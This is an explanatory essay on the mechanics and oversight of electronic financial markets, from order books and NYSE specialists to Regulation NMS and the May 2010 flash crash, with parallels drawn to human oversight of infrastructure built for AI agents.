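# What machine-run financial markets show about human oversight of infrastructure built for AI agents

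## How an exchange works and what it means to oversee one

An exchange is a marketplace with common rules for who may trade, how traders make offers and which offer gets the trade. Stock exchanges deal in shares of companies, and futures exchanges deal in contracts to buy or sell something, such as wheat, a currency or a stock index, at a later date. For most of the history of both kinds, traders stood on a floor, shouted prices and signalled with their hands while exchange employees looked on. People on floors, in pits and at desks still handled the large majority of financial trades in the 1990s and early 2000s, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Trading in most major kinds of asset is now almost entirely electronic.

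The change left supervisors responsible for programs that can act faster than a person can read a price. A similar problem has begun to appear as companies rebuild websites and payment systems for AI agents. Both cases depend on how an exchange pairs a buyer with a seller and who can step in when something goes wrong.

### The order book

At the centre of an electronic exchange is the order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell. Suppose that the book for one share holds five offers:

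| Offer | Price | Shares | Time of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller C | $12.35 | 150 | 10:00:03 |
| Seller B | $12.35 | 200 | 10:00:01 |
| Seller A | $12.34 | 100 | 10:00:04 |
| Buyer D | $12.32 | 300 | 10:00:02 |
| Buyer E | $12.31 | 200 | 10:00:00 |

The lowest offer to sell, or ask, is $12.34, and the highest offer to buy, or bid, is $12.32. Traders call the two-cent gap the bid-ask spread. Nothing trades yet because no buyer will pay what any seller asks.

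A new buyer now sends a limit order, which names the worst price the buyer will accept. The order is for 100 shares at $12.33 or less. Nobody is selling that cheaply, so the order joins the book. It becomes the highest bid, and the spread narrows to one cent.

Another buyer is in more of a hurry and sends a market order for 250 shares, which trades at once at the best prices available. The lowest offer is filled first, so Seller A sells all 100 shares at $12.34. B and C are both offering shares at $12.35, and offers at the same price are filled in order of arrival. B's offer arrived two seconds before C's, so B sells the remaining 150 shares and C sells none. The buyer has paid an average of $12.346 per share, and the lowest remaining offer is $12.35.

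B still has 50 shares on offer and decides to cancel. If the cancellation reaches the exchange while those shares are still in the book, the exchange removes them and C moves to the front of the queue. If a buy order arrives first, B sells the shares and receives a message that the cancellation came too late.

Part of an order can trade immediately while the rest waits. The first version of *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2020) gives the example of a limit order to buy 600 shares at 12.35 when sellers are offering 100 at 12.34 and 200 at 12.35. The buyer gets those 300 shares straight away, and a bid for the other 300 stays in the book.

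The computer that applies these rules is called the matching engine. For each share, it processes orders, changes and cancellations one at a time, in the sequence it receives them. Aquilina and colleagues guess that most computer science undergraduates could write the basic program after a semester or two. The hard part is running it at huge volume with almost no delay or downtime. Even if a million messages about one share arrived at the same instant, the engine would have to process them one at a time, so exchanges move as much work as they can onto other machines. Traders' messages first reach gateways, which check that each order is complete, is within the trader's risk limit and does not look like a typing mistake (a "fat finger" error). A sequencer then merges the messages from all the gateways into a single queue for the engine.

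Trading floors also used versions of price and time priority, but computers apply them far more literally than people did. If two orders have the same price, the one that reaches the engine a millionth of a second earlier gets the trade, so trading firms pay for colocation, which is space for their own computers in the exchange's building.

A market is liquid when people can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much. The spread is one measure of liquidity, since anyone who buys at $12.34 and immediately sells at $12.32 loses two cents a share. Another is depth, the number of shares on offer at each price. *Understanding Order Types*, an investor bulletin from the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, gives the example of an investor who orders 1,000 shares when the price is $3.00, but gets only 500 at that price and pays more for the rest.

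Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment wanting to trade the same quantity. An intermediary, or market maker, fills the gap by buying from whoever wants to sell now and selling to whoever wants to buy a little later. It hopes to earn the spread between the two prices and bears the risk that the price moves in between. Market makers' obligations have varied. On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, specialists did this job and had to maintain a fair and orderly market (Federal Register, 2006). Floor traders in Chicago's futures pits also supplied liquidity, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in *Chicago Futures Market* (1989) that they had no obligation to trade when others would not, or to steady prices. Firms that trade by algorithm now do much of this work. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, calls them a major source of liquidity in its *Multi-firm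 review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

### Three layers of supervision

Staff at the trading firm are closest to the trading. The European Commission's *General Organisational Requirements* (2016), which the industry calls RTS 6 and British firms also follow, sets out their duties. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it live, and so must a risk-control team that does not answer to that trader. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithm works.

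Staff at the exchange form the next layer of oversight. The SEC's *Staff Paper on Cross-Market Regulatory Coordination* explains that an American stock exchange is a self-regulatory organisation, which the law requires to enforce the rules on its own members. Futures exchanges had a similar job. In 1989, according to GAO, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) employed 28 professional investigators and the Chicago Board of Trade employed 19.

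The government regulator is the layer furthest from the trading, and it spends much of its effort checking the other two. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, did some surveillance of its own in the 1980s, but it relied on the exchanges to find and punish most abuses and reviewed how well they did it. The FCA worked in a comparable way when it examined ten trading firms for its 2025 review, reading their self-assessments, asking for data and holding meetings. It found adequate automatic checks on orders at all ten, but at some firms the compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders effectively. A regulator that far from the trading depends heavily on what firms write down and on whether someone inside them can challenge the traders.

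### Four tests of practical oversight

A duty to supervise is of little use to people who cannot carry it out. Practical oversight is the ability of people to see what machines do, understand it, stop it in time and hold someone responsible. These four tests are separate, so a market can pass one and fail another. They have no legal standing, but they allow a comparison between computerized exchanges and the old trading floors, which had a mixed record themselves.

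Supervisors of a Chicago futures floor learned about trading from paper records, floor observers and complaints. For each customer order, the brokerage wrote and time-stamped a ticket, and a booth on the floor wrote and stamped another. A runner carried the second ticket to the broker in the pit, or a clerk flashed the order by hand signal. The broker traded by voice and noted the trade on the ticket, which the booth stamped again on its return. Until 1986, the official record placed each trade only within a half-hour period. After that it placed each trade within a minute, but a busy minute could contain hundreds of trades. CME also posted a full-time observer to each quarter of its floor, but traders knew who the observers were, and GAO reported that watching the floor produced few leads. Supervisors relied on complaints from members and customers, which started 133 of CME's 164 investigations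 in 1988, according to GAO's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Chicago Futures Exchanges' Detection of Trade Practice Abuses* (1989).

To understand the trading on their exchange, CME's compliance staff reviewed the profits and losses of individual members. Most members had a recognisable style, including a usual number of trades a day and appetite for risk, so staff had reason to look more closely when a member made high profits from a sudden change of habit. Investigators could then interview the trader. Knowing how people behaved would be less useful once software did the trading, and GAO's *Futures Market*, a September 1989 report on automation, urged the CFTC to acquire the expertise to assess the systems that the exchanges were planning.

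The New York Stock Exchange could halt trading in a stock when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance. Its rules, as filed with the SEC, required an indication of the likely price as soon as practicable after such a halt. According to another NYSE filing, a Floor Official gave an impartial assessment of unusual situations and guidance on the price when supply and demand were far apart. The halt gave people a chance to look at the imbalance before trading resumed.

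**Hold responsible.** In April 1985 the Chicago Board of Trade expelled three members and fined them $50,000 each for arranging trades among themselves at customers' expense. Other members had complained, and investigators had reconstructed the trades. The exchange could identify, question and punish the people responsible, but proof was often harder to get. GAO's *Futures Markets* (1989) explains that dishonest traders could alter the recorded time of a trade so that a bad price looked like a fair one from a few minutes earlier. Federal agents had to go undercover in the pits before the Justice Department indicted 46 floor participants in August 1989. GAO concluded that exact, complete and independent timing of trades would have exposed most of the kinds of abuse in those indictments. For this purpose at least, computer records seemed likely to be better than the floor's.

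### Approving each action, or setting limits

Supervisors can approve each action before it happens, or they can set limits in advance, watch, and intervene when something goes wrong. The New York Stock Exchange required specialists to get a Floor Official's approval for certain purchases above the last price and certain sales below it, until the change in the 2006 Federal Register notice removed that step. A similar requirement applied to certain dealers' trades more than one or two dollars away from the last sale. The exchange deleted it in 2015, when it was already moot, according to a later NYSE filing.

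RTS 6 relies on limits. Under the *General Organisational Requirements*, someone chosen by senior management must authorise an algorithm before the firm first uses it and before any substantial update. The firm also sets limits on the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of markets it trades in, and software blocks orders that break these limits. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system shuts off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Staff must receive an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must be able to cancel all its waiting orders immediately. People approve individual trades only as an exception, when the controls have blocked an order that the firm still wants to send.

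Five seconds is quick for a person, but the exchange records that Aquilina and colleagues use are accurate to a millionth of a second, and many orders can go through before anyone reads the alert. Until then the limits are the only protection, so much depends on whether someone chose them well, perhaps months earlier and with a different kind of problem in mind.

### AI agents and the infrastructure built for them

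An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from traditional software, which cannot adapt to a vaguely worded task. Agent-native infrastructure means websites, identity systems, payment systems and application programming interfaces (APIs, through which one program requests data or actions from another) designed mainly for AI agents. Much of the present web suits agents badly. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide for web developers by Kulikowski and More, calls pages with shifting layouts and complicated hover effects "functionally broken for agents". Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, is one of the firms building replacements, including protocols that let an agent identify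 itself and pay. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, the company's account of its plans, Galilee, Papper and Galloni imagine an agent arriving at a website with a wallet and "a budget the human set once", which is again supervision by limits.

Chan and colleagues use a similar term, agent infrastructure, in a slightly different sense. They mean systems outside the agent that shape or check what it does, as traffic lights do for drivers. Their examples include tying an agent's actions to a legally responsible person, letting a user intervene, and undoing an agent's mistakes. A website can be agent-native and have none of these safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists infrastructure for agents as a subject for research.

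Financial markets are a useful precedent because they are a large and unusually well documented case of people rebuilding infrastructure for machine users. Exchanges became machine-native markets, with rules, speeds and connections that suit computer traders. For research by Aquilina and colleagues, the FCA used its legal powers to obtain about 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering 43 trading days in 2015 and including failed attempts to trade or cancel. Markets are a weaker guide to what limits on AI agents can cover. An order consists of little more than a share, a price, a quantity and a direction, and a computer can check all of these before the order goes through. It is much less obvious what to check when somebody asks an agent to find a suitable insurance policy and buy it.

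## Before 2010: exchanges rebuild themselves for computer traders

Computers took over trading in different American shares at different times. Manual trading floors still dominated when Congress ordered a national market linking the exchanges in 1975, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a public consultation on changes in the stock market. Shares listed on Nasdaq were among the first to move to computer trading. Before 2002, many of the firms trading them already filled most orders automatically. These firms included electronic communication networks (ECNs), private systems that match orders by computer and publish their best prices. Shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), nearly 80% of the American market by value, traded mainly by hand until October 2006.

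ECNs changed who supervised trading. The law treated an ECN as a kind of broker, so its operator, unlike an exchange, had no duty to watch the market for abuse. By 2010, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, was doing that work. An ECN had no trading floor to observe, so FINRA's staff depended on records.

### The specialist's two duties

On the NYSE floor, each stock had a specialist, who worked at a fixed post with an electronic display of incoming orders while brokers carrying other orders gathered in front. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005) describes the specialist's two duties. Specialists had to use their firm's own money to offset a shortage of buyers or sellers (the "affirmative obligation"), and they had to refrain from trading when customers could trade with each other (the "negative obligation"). They had to maintain an orderly market,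 which Mondo Visione's *End of the Road or New Beginning for NYSE Specialists* defines as one with continuous prices and depth, and without unreasonable price jumps between sales.

In principle, a single specialist nearly met all four tests of practical oversight. The specialist saw the orders, knew the stock, could trade against a sudden price move and was personally accountable. The position also made it easy to cheat. If one customer wanted to sell at $12.32 and another was willing to pay $12.34, the specialist was supposed to match them, but a dishonest one could buy from the first, sell to the second and keep two cents a share.

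The SEC found that specialists did this, or otherwise traded ahead of customers, at all seven specialist firms between 1999 and 2003. Customers lost more than $158 million. The firms agreed to give up that sum and pay another $90 million in penalties.

The exchange had used software to look for such trades since the late 1980s, but people had set it up badly. It raised an alert only if the customer's order had been visible for 90 seconds (later 60). For most of the period, analysts checked each firm's alerts for only one randomly chosen day a month. The software still produced almost 4,000 alerts from 1999 to 2002, and analysts referred about 200 of them for investigation. The exchange's own auditors had warned that the settings were too loose. The NYSE settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

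### Prices in cents

In early 2001 American exchanges cut the smallest step between two share prices from a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, to one cent. A trader could get ahead of everyone waiting at a given price by offering one cent more. Fewer shares were available at the best price, and a large order was more likely to be filled at several different prices.

*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) describes how investors handled large orders before and after computers took over the work. A pension fund that wanted 30,000 shares of IBM might once have hired a floor broker to stand at the IBM post and buy a little at a time, using judgement to avoid pushing up the price. A program could do much the same job more cheaply. For an average large NYSE stock, electronic orders, cancellations and trade reports rose from about 35 a minute just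 after the change to about 250 a minute at the end of 2005. Trading volume per message fell from about $7,000 to $1,100.

Clerks at the specialists' posts on the exchange floor typed all day to match orders, report trades and update prices, and according to Hendershott and colleagues they "still were barely keeping up". The exchange automated price updates in 2003.

The surveillance software ignored trades made when the gap between the specialist's bid and ask was below 6.25 cents. That threshold was sensible when no smaller gap was possible, but the exchange kept it until June 2002, nearly a year and a half after the switch to cents, and then lowered it only to five cents. Although the software still worked as designed, the switch had made its limit useless, so specialists could take a few cents at a time without setting off an alert.

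### Regulation NMS ties the venues together

Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, sets rules for a market in which the same share trades in many places. Its best-known rule requires trading venues to have procedures that prevent "trade-throughs", meaning trades at a worse price than another venue is publicly offering. If one exchange shows 100 shares for sale at $12.34, a second exchange cannot normally fill a buyer's order for 100 shares at $12.35. The second exchange can instead send the order to the first or return it to the buyer.

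The rule protects only the best price on each exchange, and only if a computer can trade against that price automatically. Earlier rules had also protected manual prices, and exchanges had passed orders to each other through a partly manual system. Under the new rule, an exchange that relied on a person to complete trades risked other venues ignoring its prices. The NYSE began offering fully automated access to its prices in October 2006, and the SEC names the rule as an important reason.

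The SEC compared trading in NYSE-listed shares before and after:

| Trading in NYSE-listed shares | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Portion traded on the NYSE itself | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Average time for the NYSE to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Shares traded per day | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

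Over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, that is a rise from about 120 trades a second to more than 900. The SEC warned that these figures do not show whether the market had become better or worse for long-term investors.

Between 2005 and late 2009, the portion of trading in NYSE-listed shares that the exchange's supervisors could see fell from nearly four-fifths to a quarter. The rest had spread to other exchanges, five active ECNs, about 32 dark pools (private venues that do not publish their best prices) and more than 200 brokers that filled orders themselves. Regulation NMS had linked prices across these venues, but someone who spread suspicious orders among them would leave only a fragment of the pattern at each.

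Next, in July 2008, the NYSE proposed replacing its specialists with "designated market makers" (SEC, 2008). It also planned to speed up trading, partly by cutting the message traffic between its systems and the market makers. The SEC approved the plan that October. The new market makers could share trades on an equal footing with other orders in the book, whereas specialists had been expected to yield to those orders.

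By then trading firms using their own money and fast computers did much of the specialists' former work. Korsmo (2013) wrote in *High-Frequency Trading* that such firms had largely driven out traditional market makers. The new firms had no general duty to buy when everyone else was selling. The SEC pointed out that they typically did not deal directly with customers, so they might have no long-standing relationships to keep them trading on a bad day. The specialists' record was poor enough that few customers had reason to miss them in normal times, but their departure removed a person whose job was to respond when a price began to move for no good reason.

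### What exchanges sold to fast firms

Exchanges competed for these firms' business by selling them speed and paying them to trade. The SEC regulated colocation, so an exchange needed approval before offering it and could not set unfairly discriminatory terms. A ban on colocation might have achieved little, because a nearby landlord could have rented space to the firms instead, possibly outside the SEC's authority.

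Specialists had also enjoyed an advantage of time and place, but it came with their two duties. Colocated firms paid rent for a similar advantage without taking on those duties, although any firm could rent space. The SEC asked whether colocated firms should have obligations too, such as a duty to keep offering to trade or a ban on pushing prices in certain conditions.

Exchanges also sold direct data feeds. The public feed combined the best prices from all exchanges, so each exchange first had to send its data to a central processor. The processor took an average of just under 5 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to handle a price for NYSE-listed shares and 5.9 milliseconds for Nasdaq shares. A direct feed skipped this step and could also show orders waiting at prices below the best bid or above the best ask, most of which the public feed left out.

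An exchange could not send data to its direct customers before sending it to the processor that produced the public feed. Direct customers still received the data first, and the SEC had decided in 2005 not to make exchanges delay their direct feeds until the public feed caught up. Anyone watching the public feed, including a supervisor, therefore saw slightly older data than the fastest traders did.

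The third attraction was a rebate. Under "maker-taker" pricing, an exchange charges the trader whose order executes immediately and pays the trader whose order was waiting in the book. Regulation NMS caps the charge at 0.3 cents a share for trades at an exchange's best displayed price. If an exchange charges 0.3 cents and pays back 0.25, a market maker that buys 1,000 shares at $12.32 and sells them at the same price makes nothing on the trades but collects $5 in rebates, while the exchange keeps $1. Earning that $5 takes more than $24,000 of trading, so a firm needs computers and enormous volume to survive on rebates.

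Rebates rewarded firms for keeping offers in the book, which helped traders who wanted to deal at once. They also rewarded firms for being first in the queue, since a firm earned the rebate only when its offer traded. The SEC asked whether some firms traded only to collect rebates and gave the market little in return. Exchanges later created special order types that helped fast firms keep their place in the queue.

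### Distance as a cost

The value of being close comes from the speed of light. Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second in air but only about 200,000 in the glass of an optical fibre. Chicago's futures exchanges are roughly 1,200 kilometres from the data centres in New Jersey where American shares trade. The travel time is the distance divided by the speed:

- through fibre, 1,200 ÷ 200,000 = 0.006 seconds, or 6 milliseconds;
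- through air, 1,200 ÷ 300,000 = 0.004 seconds, or 4 milliseconds.

A firm that sends prices by microwave radio can therefore beat a rival with a perfectly straight fibre by 2 milliseconds. Real cables are longer because they bend around hills and follow roads and railways. Every 10 extra kilometres of fibre adds 50 microseconds (millionths of a second), so a straighter route is worth money even when it shortens the journey only slightly. A person takes a fifth of a second or more to react to something on a screen, about 100 times the 2-millisecond gap between microwave and fibre.

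The same arithmetic applies inside a data centre. A signal takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of fibre. If one customer's server sits 20 metres from the matching engine and another's sits 120 metres away, the closer customer has a half-microsecond lead on every order. An exchange can remove this lead by giving both customers 120 metres of cable and coiling the spare length beside the closer server.

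Equal cables are a fairness rule that staff can check with a measuring device before trading starts, so nobody has to judge individual orders at high speed. The rule covers only customers who have paid for space in the building, and it equalises only the cable. The SEC noted that processing and message queues also cause delays, and asked whether an exchange could guarantee equal latency at all. Small differences in speed kept gaining value. Aquilina and colleagues wrote in 2021 that firms had measured the speed race in milliseconds a decade earlier and now measured it in microseconds and even nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

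### The evidence that automation helped investors

Trading became cheaper as it became more automated, but this does not prove that automation was the cause. Computer traders may prefer shares that are already cheap to trade. To separate the two explanations, Hendershott and colleagues used the NYSE's 2003 decision to have software take over updating prices.

This "autoquote" system published a new best price as soon as the order book changed, so algorithms could react to the current book without waiting for a clerk. The exchange introduced it for six large, active stocks on January 29, 2003, for more than 200 others over the next two months, and for all the rest on May 27. On each day of the changeover, the researchers could compare stocks that had the new system with stocks that were still waiting for it. A general rise in the market would affect both groups and so cancel out. Their sample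 covered 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003.

In the most active fifth of stocks, electronic messages rose by about 50%, far more than human traders were likely to have caused. Among the largest companies, trading costs, measured as the distance between a trade's price and the midpoint between bid and ask, fell by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a percent). That is 17 cents on a $10,000 trade, which cost an average of $3.67 on this measure between 2001 and 2005. A typical stock in the group traded about $112 million a day, so the saving was around $1,900 per stock per day.

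Fewer shares were on offer at the best price after the change. In principle, this could have cost an investor with a big order more than the narrower spread saved. Hendershott and colleagues calculated that a rise in algorithmic trading large enough to cut the quoted spread by 10% would reduce the quantity on offer by only about 4%, and concluded that even large investors probably gained overall. They found no reliable effect among smaller companies, but the exchange had switched most of those on together at the end, which left little to compare.

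Revenues from supplying liquidity rose, which surprised the researchers. They had expected computers to reduce those revenues by undercutting human market makers. Algorithms seem to have saved money by updating out-of-date prices before better-informed traders could trade on them. The algorithms' owners kept some of the saving, perhaps because only a few firms had good algorithms at first.

This is strong evidence that automated quoting made large companies' shares cheaper to trade in ordinary conditions, but the market was calm and generally rising during the experiment. Hendershott and colleagues raised this objection. They noted that some Nasdaq market makers had refused to answer their phones in the 1987 crash, and suggested that algorithmic traders might turn off their machines when prices plunged.

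The experiment also took place while the NYSE floor still had specialists, who executed most trades by hand, and the exchange handled about 80% of trading in the shares it listed. The results therefore show what happened when computers joined a market centred on people. They are much weaker evidence about the market of 2009, when most of those people had gone.

The SEC noted that the stock market's systems worked well in the autumn of 2008, when volume and volatility reached record highs, and that people could generally trade at the displayed prices. But that crisis lasted for weeks, so firms had time to adjust their programs between trading days.

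Investors seem to have gained more from the replacement of manual trading than from firms' later competition on speed. Aquilina and colleagues cite research in which most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

### What the SEC did not know in January 2010

The SEC published its concept release in January 2010 to ask for information, and said it had reached no final conclusions. It had no agreed definition of high-frequency trading, and estimates of such trading varied widely, though they typically put it at half of American share volume or more. Hendershott and colleagues had cited an estimate from 2007 that algorithms handled a third of American volume. These figures cannot be read as a single trend, because algorithmic trading should have been the larger category, since it included the programs that pension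 funds used to split up their orders. The later spread of electronic trading to most major markets doesn't show how much trading was automated either, since a person may still start an electronic trade by pressing a button.

Public reports were too coarse to show what fast traders were doing. They showed how quickly a venue filled orders only to a tenth of a second, while the fastest firms measured their delays in microseconds (millionths of a second). For orders that had to wait in the book, the shortest reporting category was zero to nine seconds. The reports also left out how long cancelled orders had been on display, although some market-making strategies cancelled 90% or more of their orders, often within a second.

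The SEC therefore could not tell how dependable the new liquidity was. Critics called it "phantom liquidity" that would vanish when investors needed it most. But many firms, each constantly changing its offers, might together have produced a fairly steady price. The SEC asked for data that could settle the question, and for any evidence that fast firms traded more or less in times of stress.

The SEC was equally unsure how to tell harmful strategies from useful ones. A firm might send and cancel a burst of orders to trick other algorithms into moving the price, or look for signs of a large buyer and buy first. Both could resemble ordinary trading. A single firm could also run helpful and harmful strategies at the same time, so a rule aimed at a type of firm might restrict the wrong activity. The SEC asked whether regulators could recognise a harmful strategy by an objective sign, such as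 whether it traded with or against the direction of prices.

Some of the firms were also outside the usual system of supervision because they were not registered brokers and FINRA members. The SEC asked whether all trading firms should have to register and join. It also raised the possibility that many firms were running similar strategies, so that the same event could cause heavy losses at all of them and make prices swing. The public had until April 21, 2010 to reply.

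## May 2010: the flash crash and the attempts to explain it

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, fifteen days after the SEC's deadline for replies, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. No news explained either movement. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. People soon called the episode the flash crash. It gave the SEC a case to study on a question it had already asked, which was whether fast firms would keep trading in times of stress.

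### Thirteen minutes of selling

The fall was steepest at first in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 when the index is at 1,100. E-minis trade only on CME's electronic system. A fund manager who owns many shares can hedge against a fall by selling E-minis. If prices drop, the gain on the futures offsets part of the loss on the shares.

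Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and the cost of insurance against a Greek default had risen. Until the early afternoon, May 6 was "a significant, but not extraordinary, down day", according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was instructed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the final report by staff of the two agencies, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*. The staff did not name the company, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) identify it as Waddell & Reed in a different paper with the same main title.

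Tying sales to volume is meant to protect the seller, since the program slows down when few people are trading. But volume is a poor guide to the number of willing buyers. Suppose 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, and the program sells 4,500 in the next. Some go to intermediaries who do not want to keep them and sell them to each other, and every resale counts as volume. If the reselling doubles the volume to 100,000 contracts, the program sells 9,000 in the following minute, although no new buyer has arrived. The program had no minimum price and no rule that spread the sales over the whole afternoon, either of which would have interrupted this loop.

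It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. The first buyers included high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, as well as investors who wanted to keep the contracts. Arbitrageurs, who buy in one market and sell much the same thing for more in another, also bought E-minis. At the same time, they sold shares, or units of the SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that follows the same index and trades like a share, which passed the selling on to the stock market.

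By 2:45:28, waiting orders to buy E-minis totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the quantity at the start of the day. The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

### Half a second of falling prices and a five-second pause

Craig Donohue, the chief executive of CME's parent company, described the last moments of the fall to the agencies' advisory committee in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010). The E-mini dropped 12.75 points, more than 1% of its value, in about half a second as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. It fell the last 6 of those points in 5 milliseconds.

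Stop orders caused those last 6 points of the fall. A stop order to sell becomes an immediate sell order when the price falls to a level the trader has chosen. When the E-mini reached 1,062, a stop order for 150 contracts pushed it down to 1,060.25. That set off other stop orders, which took the price to 1,059 and set off another order for 150 contracts. This one drove the price to 1,056, low enough to set off still more stop orders.

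CME's software looks for chains of this kind. If stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 points, the matching engine pauses trading for five seconds. Traders can still send, change and cancel orders during the pause. An auction then sets a single price at which trading resumes, as at the start of the day. On May 6 the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 after such a pause and rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

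No one at CME had to decide on the pause, and no one could have decided in time, because the last 6 points took about a fortieth of a person's reaction time. People had chosen the 6-point threshold and the five-second length of the pause beforehand.

Donohue credited the pause with ending the fall, and the timing fits. The same software had halted the E-mini several times in the autumn of 2008. But Aldrich and colleagues found another event at almost the same time. Some SPY trades were appearing late on the public price feed, and the delay began to grow at about the start of the crash. Once it reached 90 seconds, a rule required the feed to mark the trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned when the labels showed which ones to ignore. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary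 and tenuous. The delay may have been only a symptom of the rush of trading, and the pause may have helped to clear it. Because the two possible causes came so close together, it is hard to say how much the pause achieved.

### Shares at one cent and at $100,000

Some shares kept falling while the E-mini recovered. About 86% of securities never traded as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. But between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. A share of Apple sold for almost $100,000, and Accenture fell from about $40 to a cent before returning to $39.51 by 2:50.

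These prices came from "stub quotes". Specialists had once had a duty to buy when others would not, but by 2010 market makers on stock exchanges only had to offer both to buy and to sell. A firm that wanted to stay out of the market could meet this requirement by bidding a cent and asking $100,000. Nobody expected such offers to trade, but when all the better bids had gone, market orders to sell were filled at the stub bids.

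Many of the sell orders came from small investors who had placed stop orders to protect against losses. Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less, were the sellers in about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and in about 90% over the next five minutes.

ETFs made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more. In May, CFTC and SEC staff suggested several possible explanations. Market makers in an ETF usually protect themselves by trading the shares or futures it follows, which was difficult while those prices were swinging. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for almost all ETFs. The rules allow this "self-help" when another exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond, but it may have cut sellers off from the largest group of buyers.

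### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues, all four of whom had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, had a confidential record of every regular E-mini trade during main trading hours from May 3 to May 6. The record included account numbers for the buyer and the seller, whereas outside researchers usually have to guess which trades come from high-frequency firms.

They used the first three days to identify intermediaries, accounts that never built up a large position and whose holdings kept returning to their usual level. They classed those with a markedly larger share of trading as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. Accounts kept their labels on May 6, so a firm that behaved differently in the crash stayed in the sample.

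Over the four days, these intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, or 8% of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. Intermediaries could pass contracts along quickly, but they would not hold tens of thousands of them until long-term buyers turned up. Kirilenko and colleagues connect this with a theory by Huang and Wang, in which being ready to trade at all times costs money, so market makers keep too little capacity for a rare rush of selling. The price then has to fall until someone is willing to buy, even if nothing has happened to the companies in the index.

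The researchers also compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price, second by second. On the three ordinary days, market makers tended to buy when the price was falling, while high-frequency traders tended to buy when it was rising. After a second in which high-frequency traders bought more than they sold, the price usually rose and stayed higher for the next 20 seconds. They also often took the last contracts available at a price just before it changed. This is consistent with latency arbitrage, in which a fast trader profits by trading at an out-of-date price before whoever posted it can cancel.

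On May 6, the statistical pattern for high-frequency traders did not change when the price collapsed, but the pattern for market makers did. Both groups bought more than they sold as the price fell. These findings count against the claim that fast firms caused the crash by all dumping their holdings. They are a weaker defence of those firms' usual strategy of taking the last few offers at a price, which does little damage if new offers arrive at once but may do a lot when hardly any are left.

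The data also covered only completed trades, so the study could not measure how much liquidity disappeared when firms canceled all their bids and stopped trading. The agencies' preliminary review of the order book did find that some active traders had partly withdrawn. The study does not independently confirm the official account either, because the agencies' staff had relied partly on an early version of the study.

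### How much the large seller mattered

CME Group, the exchange's parent company, disputed the emphasis on the mutual fund company on October 1, the day the agencies published their final report. It pointed out that the company had made less than 5% of E-mini sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and more than half of its own sales while the price was rising. Other traders did not know how much it planned to sell. Earlier in the year, in a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed had said that it was one of about 250 firms trading the E-mini during the fall, and that the market normally absorbed trades of that size easily.

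The official figures support CME on the second point. If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45, it had 40,000 left, or 53% of its order. It finished at around 2:51, so it sold more than 6,000 contracts a minute in the last six minutes, over twice its earlier rate, while the price rose. Heavy selling therefore did not always push the price down. It did so when few buyers were left, and the program's own selling in the first 13 minutes had helped to exhaust demand.

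The 5% figure supports CME's case less than it seems to. The program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume fell whenever trading sped up. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, the program's share would be only 4.5%. A small share is also what one would expect if other traders were rapidly reselling contracts, which is how the feedback works. CME also had a commercial interest in showing that its market and its customers had behaved properly.

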